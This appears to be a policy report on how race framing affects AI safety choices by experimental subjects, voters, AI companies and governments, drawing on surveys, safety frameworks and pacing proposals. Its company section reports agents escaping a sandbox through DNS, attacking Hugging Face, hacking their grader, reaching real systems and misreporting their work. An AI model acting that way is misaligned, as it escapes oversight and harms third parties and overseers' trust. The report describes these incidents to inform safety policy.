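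The evidence on simple labels is less consistent. In an experiment with 48 people, cooperation was 35 percentage points higher when the game was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Wall Street Game". A later experiment with 448 people found a gap of about 19 points. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists both among 11 experiments with mixed results, and *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports higher contributions when the game had the Wall Street name. A label that refers to countries does not necessarily make people hostile. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* describes a 1974 experiment in which people cooperated more in "international negotiations" than in "economic bargaining".

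*Framing and repeated competition* (Masiliūnas and Nax, 2020) examined why the wording of a game's instructions might matter. In one game, two players invested money and shared a prize in proportion to their investments. People invested 16% more when the instructions used business wording than when they used abstract wording. In a second game, the best response to a more aggressive rival was to be more aggressive too, and the business wording raised the average choice by 60%. In a third, the best response was to back off, and the wording had no significant effect.

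The wording seems to have mainly led people to expect aggression from the other player. If it had mainly made them want to beat each other, it should have increased aggression in all three games. Race framing could likewise make a developer careless by lowering its trust in a rival, even without making it more hostile.

The effect also shrank as people saw what others did. That is mildly encouraging for AI, but companies see each other's releases far more easily than each other's safety tests, so a company that wrongly expects a rival to skip its tests may never discover its mistake. Governments often know even less about foreign military programmes.

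### An experiment that would isolate race framing

A direct test of whether race language affects play would use the AI race game with the same payoffs but two sets of instructions. One group would read about a race for technological supremacy, while the other would read that two participants each collect steps and the one with more gets a bonus. Both versions would label the options Safe and Unsafe, since those words may also affect choices. Any systematic difference in play would then come from the race language.

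Adding a version without rivalry would separate the effect of the words from the effect of competition:

| | Plain instructions | Race instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Each player wins by reaching a fixed target | Neither | Race words only |
| Only the player who is ahead wins | Rivalry only | Both |

The target would need to be about as hard to reach as beating a rival. Otherwise players in one row might take more risks just because their prize was harder to win.

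The first move would give the cleanest comparison, because after that players react to each other. Before it, researchers could test whether race words change expectations by asking players what they expect the rival to do and paying for correct answers. To test whether the words increase enmity, they could let players give up some of their own money to reduce the rival's winnings. A maximum risk of 60% would suit the test better than 10%, because at 10% Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does, so expectations matter less.

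The experiment would need more people than the 338 in the AI race study. If the wording changed the share of people who began with Unsafe by ten percentage points, researchers would need nearly 400 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Survey experiments can reach that many people more cheaply, but they measure opinions rather than choices that cost the participants money.

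## Surveys: whether race language changes what the public wants

Most surveys about the AI race are ordinary polls. They can measure whether Americans care about staying ahead of China, but not whether hearing about a race made them care. Testing that requires a survey experiment, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different texts and then ask them all the same question. A difference in their answers shows the effect of the text.

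### A randomised test of three messages

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early direct test in 2018 and published it in GovAI's January 2019 survey report. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and matched them to a representative sample of 2,000 (GovAI, *Appendix A*). All respondents read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, weapons and cyber operations. About a quarter of the sample read nothing more, and the rest also read one of three messages.

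The nationalist message argued for much more American spending to stay ahead of China and quoted a leaked memo by a national security official. The warning described catastrophic accidents with military AI that neither country fully understood, and ended with Elon Musk's remark about a third world war. The common-humanity message repeated the warning's main paragraph but ended with the views of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared a disaster but also thought researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

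People then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages. The shares below come from GovAI's *Appendix B*, and the average scores are calculated from those shares.

| Message | Agree: more military AI | Disagree: more military AI | Average score, military AI (−2 to +2) | Agree: cooperate with China |
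|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 0.61 | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 0.54 | 46% |
| Warning | 46% | 20% | 0.45 | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 0.60 | 51% |

GovAI reports that the warning lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, but the share of respondents who agreed fell by only three percentage points. The 27% is the fall in the average score, from about 0.61 to 0.45, when "don't know" answers are counted as the overall average. If the researchers had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the fall would have been about 5%.

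Even this result is uncertain. People who read the common-humanity message saw the same paragraph of warning, and their scores barely differed from those of people who read no message. Perhaps Musk's words, rather than the warning, persuaded people, or Hawking's hopeful ending cancelled out the warning. The result may also be due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe tested three messages on two statements, and at least one of six such comparisons would show a difference this large by chance about one time in ten.

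Of the three messages, the nationalist one is closest to what companies and officials say in favour of racing, and it did not raise support for military AI. Average support was slightly lower with the message than without it, and the margin of error makes a rise of more than 0.1 points unlikely. But all four groups had already read that an arms race was beginning, so comparing them cannot show whether that claim made people more willing to spend. To test this, Zhang and Dafoe would have needed a fifth group that answered without reading the claim.

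Many people did not treat the two statements as alternatives. The correlation between the answers was −0.05, so supporters of military investment were almost as likely as opponents to want cooperation. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports a still very weak correlation of −0.12 among people who read the warning.

### Before and after hearing about China

America's New Majority Project found a much larger shift in *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), an online survey of 2,000 registered voters from May 2024. The project's partner was Gingrich360, the company of the former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich. The pollsters asked whether people preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or ones "that put limits on its development", then asked two questions about China and repeated the first question.

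Support for speed rose from 19% to 33%, and support for limits fell from 66% to 50%, after respondents answered two questions about China. One was whether the greater risk was rapid American development or slowing down and possibly letting "China and the Chinese Communist Party" take the lead. The other was how much they trusted the Party to comply with international limits on AI, and 74% had no trust in it. In the terms of the race models, the first question could raise enmity and the second could lower the expectation that a rival will be careful.

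The survey had no comparison group, so some of the change may have nothing to do with fear of China. People who had just called China the greater risk may have wanted to sound consistent, or to give the answer they thought the pollster wanted. The age pattern suggests that the questions had some effect. Among baby boomers and older voters, 49% saw a Chinese lead as the greater risk, and their support for speed rose from 14% to 30%. In Generation Z, only 23% did, and support for speed barely changed, from 34% to 35%. The pollsters did not ask again later, so the change may not have lasted.

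Answers to the question about Chinese leadership also show that people can hold a fear without changing the policy they prefer. More people named a Chinese lead as the greater risk (43%) than named rapid American development (36%), yet minutes later half of the sample still wanted limits.

Distrust of China may also lead people to want enforcement instead of speed. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups on messages about AI risk, held in July and August 2026. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. This response makes sense in an assurance game, but focus groups are too small to show how common it is.

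People may react differently to a race between companies. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey, 1,202 adults read arguments for and against testing AI programs before organisations use them for decisions in areas such as loans, jobs and medical care. Of these adults, 84% found it convincing that companies "cut corners on safety testing" to get to market before their competitors, and 60% found it convincing that too much caution would hurt innovation, so at least 44% found both arguments convincing. In the end, 79% favoured the tests, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats.

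China did not come up in any of the arguments against testing, so some of that support might disappear in a debate about national rivalry. Researchers at CISSM, the same university's centre for international security studies, have tried an argument about rivalry when asking about weapons. After people considered the argument that restraint could give enemies an advantage, 74% still favoured working for a treaty to ban the development of lethal autonomous weapons, down from 81% in 2024.

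### Wanting to lead and wanting to be careful

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) is the most recent large poll on the race itself. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June and asked how important it was for the United States to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". Some 43% said it was extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% against 34%), as were people aged 65 or over compared with those under 30 (56% against 26%).

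Only 12% thought the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, while 36% thought China was ahead, 18% thought they were level and 33% were unsure. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of them, a clear majority also put China ahead. The best-ranked models were American, so these answers may reflect news coverage or a broader idea of AI that includes robots and factories.

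Believing China is ahead does not seem to be enough to make people want to race. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put China ahead (43% against 30%), and women more likely than men (41% against 31%), but both groups were less likely to call American leadership very important. These comparisons between groups cannot show how a person's views would change if they changed their mind about who was winning.

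RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) suggests a more competitive public. In the spring of 2025, 2,000 members of RAND's panel rated the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). About 37% chose 10, and 72% chose 6 or more. People who knew more about AI rated leadership higher but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that fear of a Chinese lead comes from general views of China rather than of AI.

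RAND also concludes that the public appears to want winning the race to be a top national priority. Its survey cannot support that conclusion, because RAND did not ask people to rank leadership against other priorities. Someone who rated leadership 8 out of 10 and safety 9 would look like a supporter of the race in RAND's survey, but like an opponent in a survey that made them choose between the two.

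*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on surveys by the polling firm Change Research that asked about both competition with China and AI regulation. In March 2025, a majority of 2,299 registered voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development, but a majority also preferred stricter rules at home, even if these made American companies less competitive. In April 2026, a majority of 2,702 voters again chose stricter rules, even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less keen on stricter rules, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it.

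People can sincerely want both leadership and safety. Some value leadership but value safety more. Others may doubt that they have to choose, as many of GovAI's respondents apparently did when they supported both investment and cooperation. One argument in the Maryland survey was that caution would strengthen confidence in American AI products, in which case testing might even help the country compete.

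The choice also depends on how much of the lead would be lost and how much safety would be gained, which these questions don't specify. A voter might accept a month's delay for a test that prevents a serious accident, but refuse to fall ten years behind for a small improvement. "Stricter rules" and "losing the lead" could describe either trade-off. The Change Research result is therefore good evidence that voters don't think keeping the lead justifies every risk, but it gives little indication of how much of the lead they would give up.

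### How wording and sponsors affect the answers

Several polls have offered a choice between speed and caution, with very different descriptions of each.

| Survey | The cautious answer | The competitive answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024, first time asked | Limits on development | Development as quickly as possible | 66% to 19% |
| The same, after the China questions | Limits on development | Development as quickly as possible | 50% to 33% |
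| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A careful, controlled approach | Moving as fast as possible to be first | 75% in each party chose caution |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Using America's lead to stop any country building a powerful system | Building as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the lead may go to China | Keeping the lead | Majority for stricter rules |

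The AI Policy Institute, which surveyed 1,040 people, advocates "a more cautious path", as TIME noted when it published the results. The institute's first question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Someone worried only about China could easily choose that answer. America's New Majority Project did the reverse by telling people about the possible downsides of slowing down and nothing about what it might prevent.

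Such details affected support for autonomous weapons in a 2015 experiment, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). Support was 41% when the weapons were described as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61% when they were described as more effective and protecting American soldiers. But the second description changed the facts as well as the tone, and people have good reason to prefer a more effective weapon.

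GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* calls AI a varied and shifting concept, and surveys ask about different parts of it. The Maryland survey asked about programs that decide on loans, while the AI Policy Institute asked about "extremely powerful AI". A person can consistently want strict tests for one and want the other built quickly.

Sponsors influence polls mainly by choosing the questions and the headline. In March 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported on a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists' groups, whose members' work AI threatens. The poll found that guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than American leadership over China in technology. Results that do not suit a sponsor deserve more trust. America's New Majority Project says that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support for restrictions",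 but it also admits that rapid development remains a minority position. Pollsters on both sides found more support for caution than for speed, so sponsorship is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

### Whether officials are following voters

American leaders give the race higher priority than voters do. The White House made global dominance the main goal of its AI plan, while fewer than half of Pew's respondents called leadership very important. On the day Pew published that figure, President Trump said that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win", the South China Morning Post reported. The comparison is rough because officials did not answer the same poll questions.

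Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal limits on state AI laws. Without naming the speaker, they quoted David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, on doing "everything we can to help our companies win" and removing red tape. Some 35% agreed, 21% disagreed, and about 44% did neither. A larger share, 60%, agreed with a quotation from Pope Leo XIV asking the builders of AI to cultivate moral discernment.

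The Chinese public does not seem to want unregulated AI either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares seven countries and finds the strongest support for regulation in China, Britain and the United States. Its survey asked only whether AI requires regulation, without mentioning a rival, so Chinese respondents might also answer differently if a question reminded them of American competition.

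Race language could affect policy through public opinion if it made voters want faster AI development and officials then responded. The evidence that it makes voters want this is weak, and officials who favour fewer rules are not following a majority. Race language more likely influences officials directly, as Samm Sacks's remark to Transformer about the power of the word "China" in Washington suggests. Public opinion may even push policy towards caution. *The Coming AI Backlash*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that voters' dislike of AI makes near-zero federal regulation politically unsustainable.

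Race talk could still help politicians who want fewer rules, because voters need only tolerate that position, not demand it. In a randomised experiment by Toscano and Stone, each person considered a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI and said whether it made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Support for making companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Republican voters nationally were fairly neutral about a candidate who wanted to limit state AI laws, but those in Michigan and Louisiana were strongly opposed. None of the positions mentioned China, so the experiment cannot show whether a candidate who cited the race as a reason to limit those laws would have lost fewer votes, as the companies that pay for advertisements making that argument presumably hope.

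## Company safety decisions: what developers did under competition

A developer that delays a model may lose customers, so its decisions are better evidence of how much competition matters than a survey, where voters can favour caution without giving anything up. Several leading developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. When a company rewrites its framework, outsiders can compare the old and new rules and read the reason the company gives.

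| Date | Subject | Earlier rule or plan | New rule or decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google's AI principles | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | No list of banned uses | Competition between states |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's safety framework | No exception for what rivals do | Requirements may fall if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Another developer's behaviour |
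| February 2026 | Anthropic's safety framework | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | No promise to pause alone | Other developers would carry on |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Release in October | No release | Poor results in safety tests |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's frontier training | Continue | Stop until further safeguards are ready | Incidents involving its own agents |

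### Rules that became looser

Google wrote its list of banned uses in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. It removed the list on 4 February 2025. In a blog post that day, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead. No other company in the table cited rivalry between states so openly. But Google also wanted military customers, and its cloud computing competitors, Microsoft and Amazon, had no such pledge. The change affected what customers could do with Google's AI but not how carefully Google tested it.

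OpenAI's new clause, from April 2025, lets the company lower its testing and safeguard requirements in response to a rival's release. It must first confirm that the release has changed the risks, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The rival can be any frontier developer, American or Chinese. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar exception, because the company reasoned that a second developer adds little to a serious danger that a rival has already created.

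How much risk a second careless developer adds depends on the danger. If a criminal can already get instructions for making a pathogen from one company's model, a second model with the same flaw may not help the criminal much. But if the danger is that an AI escapes its developer's control, each careless developer adds another chance of disaster. If two developers each have an independent 10% chance of losing control of their model, the chance that at least one does is 19%, nearly double the risk from one developer alone.

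That same April, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside experts for safety tests from months to days. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both accounts could be true, since a faster test may find the same faults as before and still miss new ones that take weeks to appear.

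Anthropic retreated the most directly from a promise to stop. Its original policy, from 2023, committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures did not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that such promises made little sense if competitors were pressing ahead. The new policy added regular public reports on risk. According to *TIME*, Anthropic also said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

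Leads were so short in autumn 2026 that Anthropic might begin a delay while ahead, then be overtaken and lose its reason to continue the delay before it had fixed the problem.

### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for *The Wall Street Journal* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet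 the Bar'*, quotes Jain as wanting development to be safe inside the company as well as after a product ships.

Three days earlier, OpenAI had stopped training its latest models. It was the second halt in three months, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The first came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also moving resources towards safety.

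A smaller escape came before the September halt. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, describes an agent that was supposed to look up information inside a sandbox, a closed environment for training and tests. On 20 September it exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses, to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned that training run. ChatGPT and the company's other products kept working during the halt, so OpenAI lost research time but not existing sales.

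OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It still released GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of that month, and the model was roughly level with Anthropic's best. OpenAI may have lost weeks in the lead because of the halt, but it remained competitive.

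Competition does not always make developers careless. OpenAI had a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, ready while Google was releasing new models every couple of weeks, but OpenAI held it back. A model that lies about its work is a poor product, particularly for a company whose customers let it edit their code. Condon reports that lawmakers were also pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI therefore had commercial and political reasons to hold the model back, in addition to any concern about public safety.

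OpenAI's rivals were at least as strong in September 2026 as in April 2025, when it wrote its exception for rivals' behaviour, but in between, its agents had attacked a real company. Anthropic also became more careful after accidents of its own. It reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had reached real systems outside the test. According to 北京商报, it then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Actual accidents seem to have influenced both companies more than years of warnings about hypothetical ones, though two companies under heavy public scrutiny are a small sample.

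### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

By September 2026, some AI executives and researchers were asking for help to slow the race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that they did not think they could safely slow down alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. He expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

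A week later, Anthropic's chief executive published a plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for changing course. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly behaved agents could do together. There, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

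He rejected a complete halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models.
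2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately. It gives up some secrecy by doing so but is not obliged to slow down while others continue. In the second step, companies would slow down together, so none would lose customers by going first. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is one obstacle, because it generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

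China limits how long the second step could last. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that companies could gain this time without giving up the American lead. But Chinese models follow the best American ones within months, so if American companies slowed for two years and Chinese ones did not, the lead would disappear long before the two years ended. Amodei proposes keeping the export controls on chips, which hold China back, while seeking an agreement with it. Chinese developers might also slow down, because a company that stays close by copying the leaders has less to copy when the leaders pause.

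In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into principles for American legislation. They include compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. At least among American companies, a law would remove the disadvantage of acting alone more reliably than a promise, because a rival could not gain by refusing to sign. Amodei also welcomed a new hotline through which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other. A hotline requires much less trust than a limit on capability because neither side has to slow down to use it.

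### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

OpenAI made its own proposal in two parts. On 22 November, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) suggested a way to measure progress, and on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out the policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports their argument that rules have to be shared so that cautious laboratories are not left behind. Altman and Brockman gave the example of OpenAI's own September halt, which they said had come "at a real competitive cost".

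The two executives write that commercial competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems. In September Altman had asked the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat, to support common standards for frontier AI, so OpenAI's proposal could extend beyond an American agreement. However, Constantin notes that the November post does not specify a first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

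Perplexity, Pachocki's preferred measure, shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. At a perplexity of 2, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and lower loss means better prediction. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts OpenAI's loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. He also expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well by then.

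Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Publishing OpenAI's scores gives competitors a clearer picture of its progress, but he decided that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

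One difficulty is that companies measure loss differently. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces, called tokens, than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 91. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.91 and 0.70. The second model would seem to have reached Pachocki's danger zone, although it is no better than the first. Each company also tests its models on its own private code. An outside body could solve both problems by keeping a secret test text and measuring loss per character.

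Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, giving Anthropic's scores and offering to collaborate. He called loss an excellent research tool but, when used alone, a poor basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, so it does not include what the model gains afterwards from reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives several of Kaplan's examples, with capability scores from an index that Anthropic uses.

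| OpenAI model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Kaplan also warned that companies could alter their scores by changing the training data or the test format. His most serious objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. A company that obeyed the limit could then have a strong commercial reason to do more of such training.

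Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators could check them. His reply makes the proposal harder to game, but the proposal still lacks a penalty, so a company that would gain by going fast while others are careful could still do so. This favours Amodei's legislation over a voluntary limit.

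Measuring Chinese models might be easier than it seems, because many Chinese developers let anyone download them. Outsiders can calculate a downloaded model's loss if the developer includes the version from before reinforcement learning. But they could do so only after the model's release, which would be too late to enforce a limit on training.

### Warning of a race while running it

Anthropic's critics say it is helping to cause the race it warns about. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February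 decision to drop unilateral pauses. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some signatories were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so their complaints presumably differed. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

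Other critics focus on financial motives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when he said so. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf therefore does not want the industry to regulate itself. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) calls the proposed slowdown a "moat" that protects the companies already in front. Trent reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. Their support is consistent with Trent's suspicion, since leaders benefit from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position. But it is also consistent with a real shared fear, and Musk's and Hassabis's companies were not both in front at the time.

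In January 2026 Amodei listed AI companies among the main risks of AI, and called it "somewhat awkward" to say so as the head of one, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. He defends his approach as a "race to the top", in which a careful company that succeeds commercially shows that companies can afford to be careful, and others copy it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and that those companies then "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and he gives no figures. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

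He argues that stopping would be worse, because authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. This is a reason against all American developers stopping while China continues, but a much weaker reason against Anthropic stopping alone, since in November 2026 that would have left two other American companies, OpenAI and Google, in front. A single company has to argue that its competitors at home are less careful. Anthropic may well believe this, but OpenAI's two halts make it harder to assume. If Anthropic left, its researchers and computing power might also go to those competitors, and the race might slow less than its critics hope.

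### Chinese developers

Fewer companies in China have published a rule that they could later loosen, so there is much less to compare. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for safety and to maintain teams for managing risks. The commitments do not specify a level of danger at which a company would stop. A year later, the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers on safety. It gave its lowest grades to Chinese companies and two American ones, Meta and xAI.

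In 2023, Robin Li admitted that Baidu was presenting an imperfect Ernie Bot because the market demanded it. This is the best Chinese example of competition affecting a release. An American product had created the demand, and Li did not say that China had to win. His remark resembles what people at OpenAI told the *Financial Times* about shortened tests. It offers little evidence about dangerous capabilities, because a chatbot of that period could embarrass its maker but could not run a cyberattack by itself.

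A company that publishes no changes is not necessarily being cautious. If it has no written threshold, it can shorten its tests without breaking any promise, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out. Releasing a model for download also removes one safeguard, because the developer cannot withdraw the model if a serious fault appears. It can still stop training the next one.

### Why the motives are hard to separate

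Commercial pressure and race framing usually favour the same decision. Dropping its weapons pledge allowed Google to seek defence contracts and, according to its executives, to help democracies lead. When Kaplan spoke of competitors pressing ahead, he might have been thinking of losing sales to OpenAI, or of what would happen if a less careful developer won. Either worry would lead an executive to stop promising to pause alone.

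Companies choose their stated reasons for an audience, so those reasons do not establish why they acted. Even when a company explains a cautious decision, it may give only some of its reasons. OpenAI, for example, could have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because customers would have disliked it, and still have preferred to talk about safety.

Outsiders also cannot reliably count the decisions on each side, because they learn about rewritten rules, leaked complaints and cancelled launches, but rarely about a manager who resisted pressure and let a test run for another week. It would be more useful to compare two companies with the same commercial rivals, only one of which believed it was in a race with China. That comparison is not available because the leading American developers have all heard the same race talk for years.

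Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic added that it would expect these figures to change if developers coordinated. This is good evidence that rivals affect how Anthropic works, but it does not show how much of the effect comes from fear of losing customers and how much from the belief that somebody has to win.

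Evaluators inside the companies could collect better evidence, such as drafts of a rule or messages sent before a launch, but rivalry limits what they can publish. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could accelerate other developers, which would be a reason to remove it whether the company wanted to protect its lead or avoid speeding up the race.

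## Government decisions: what was loosened or tightened in the name of the race

A government can change safety rules for every developer in the country, while a company's changes apply only to its own models. Since 2025, the American government has cited the race as a reason to remove safety rules or decline to write them, as we would expect if race framing makes governments careless. But it has also used the race to justify some of its strictest controls on technology.

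### The argument of *Mutually Assured Deregulation*

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri, of Peking University, argues that governments have adopted a policy he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". They give up safety oversight so that their developers can move faster, and plan to write rules once they have a lead that nobody can close. If their rivals reason the same way, he argues, every country drops its rules and all of them are in more danger.

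The policy makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first improves security more than rushing harms it. Abiri disputes all three assumptions.

The evidence on leads is the strongest. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, but this did not keep its models far ahead. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. The MATH scores may exaggerate how far China caught up, because leading models had nearly mastered the test by then, so it could do little to distinguish them.

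The evidence that regulation does little harm to competitiveness comes mostly from environmental law, where researchers have usually found small effects and have found that rules sometimes lead companies to innovate. AI may be different, because a carmaker has years to meet an emissions standard, while an AI company in autumn 2026 could lose first place within two weeks. Even so, compulsory testing would probably hurt the company more than the country, as would the month's delay that Zuckerberg warned about.

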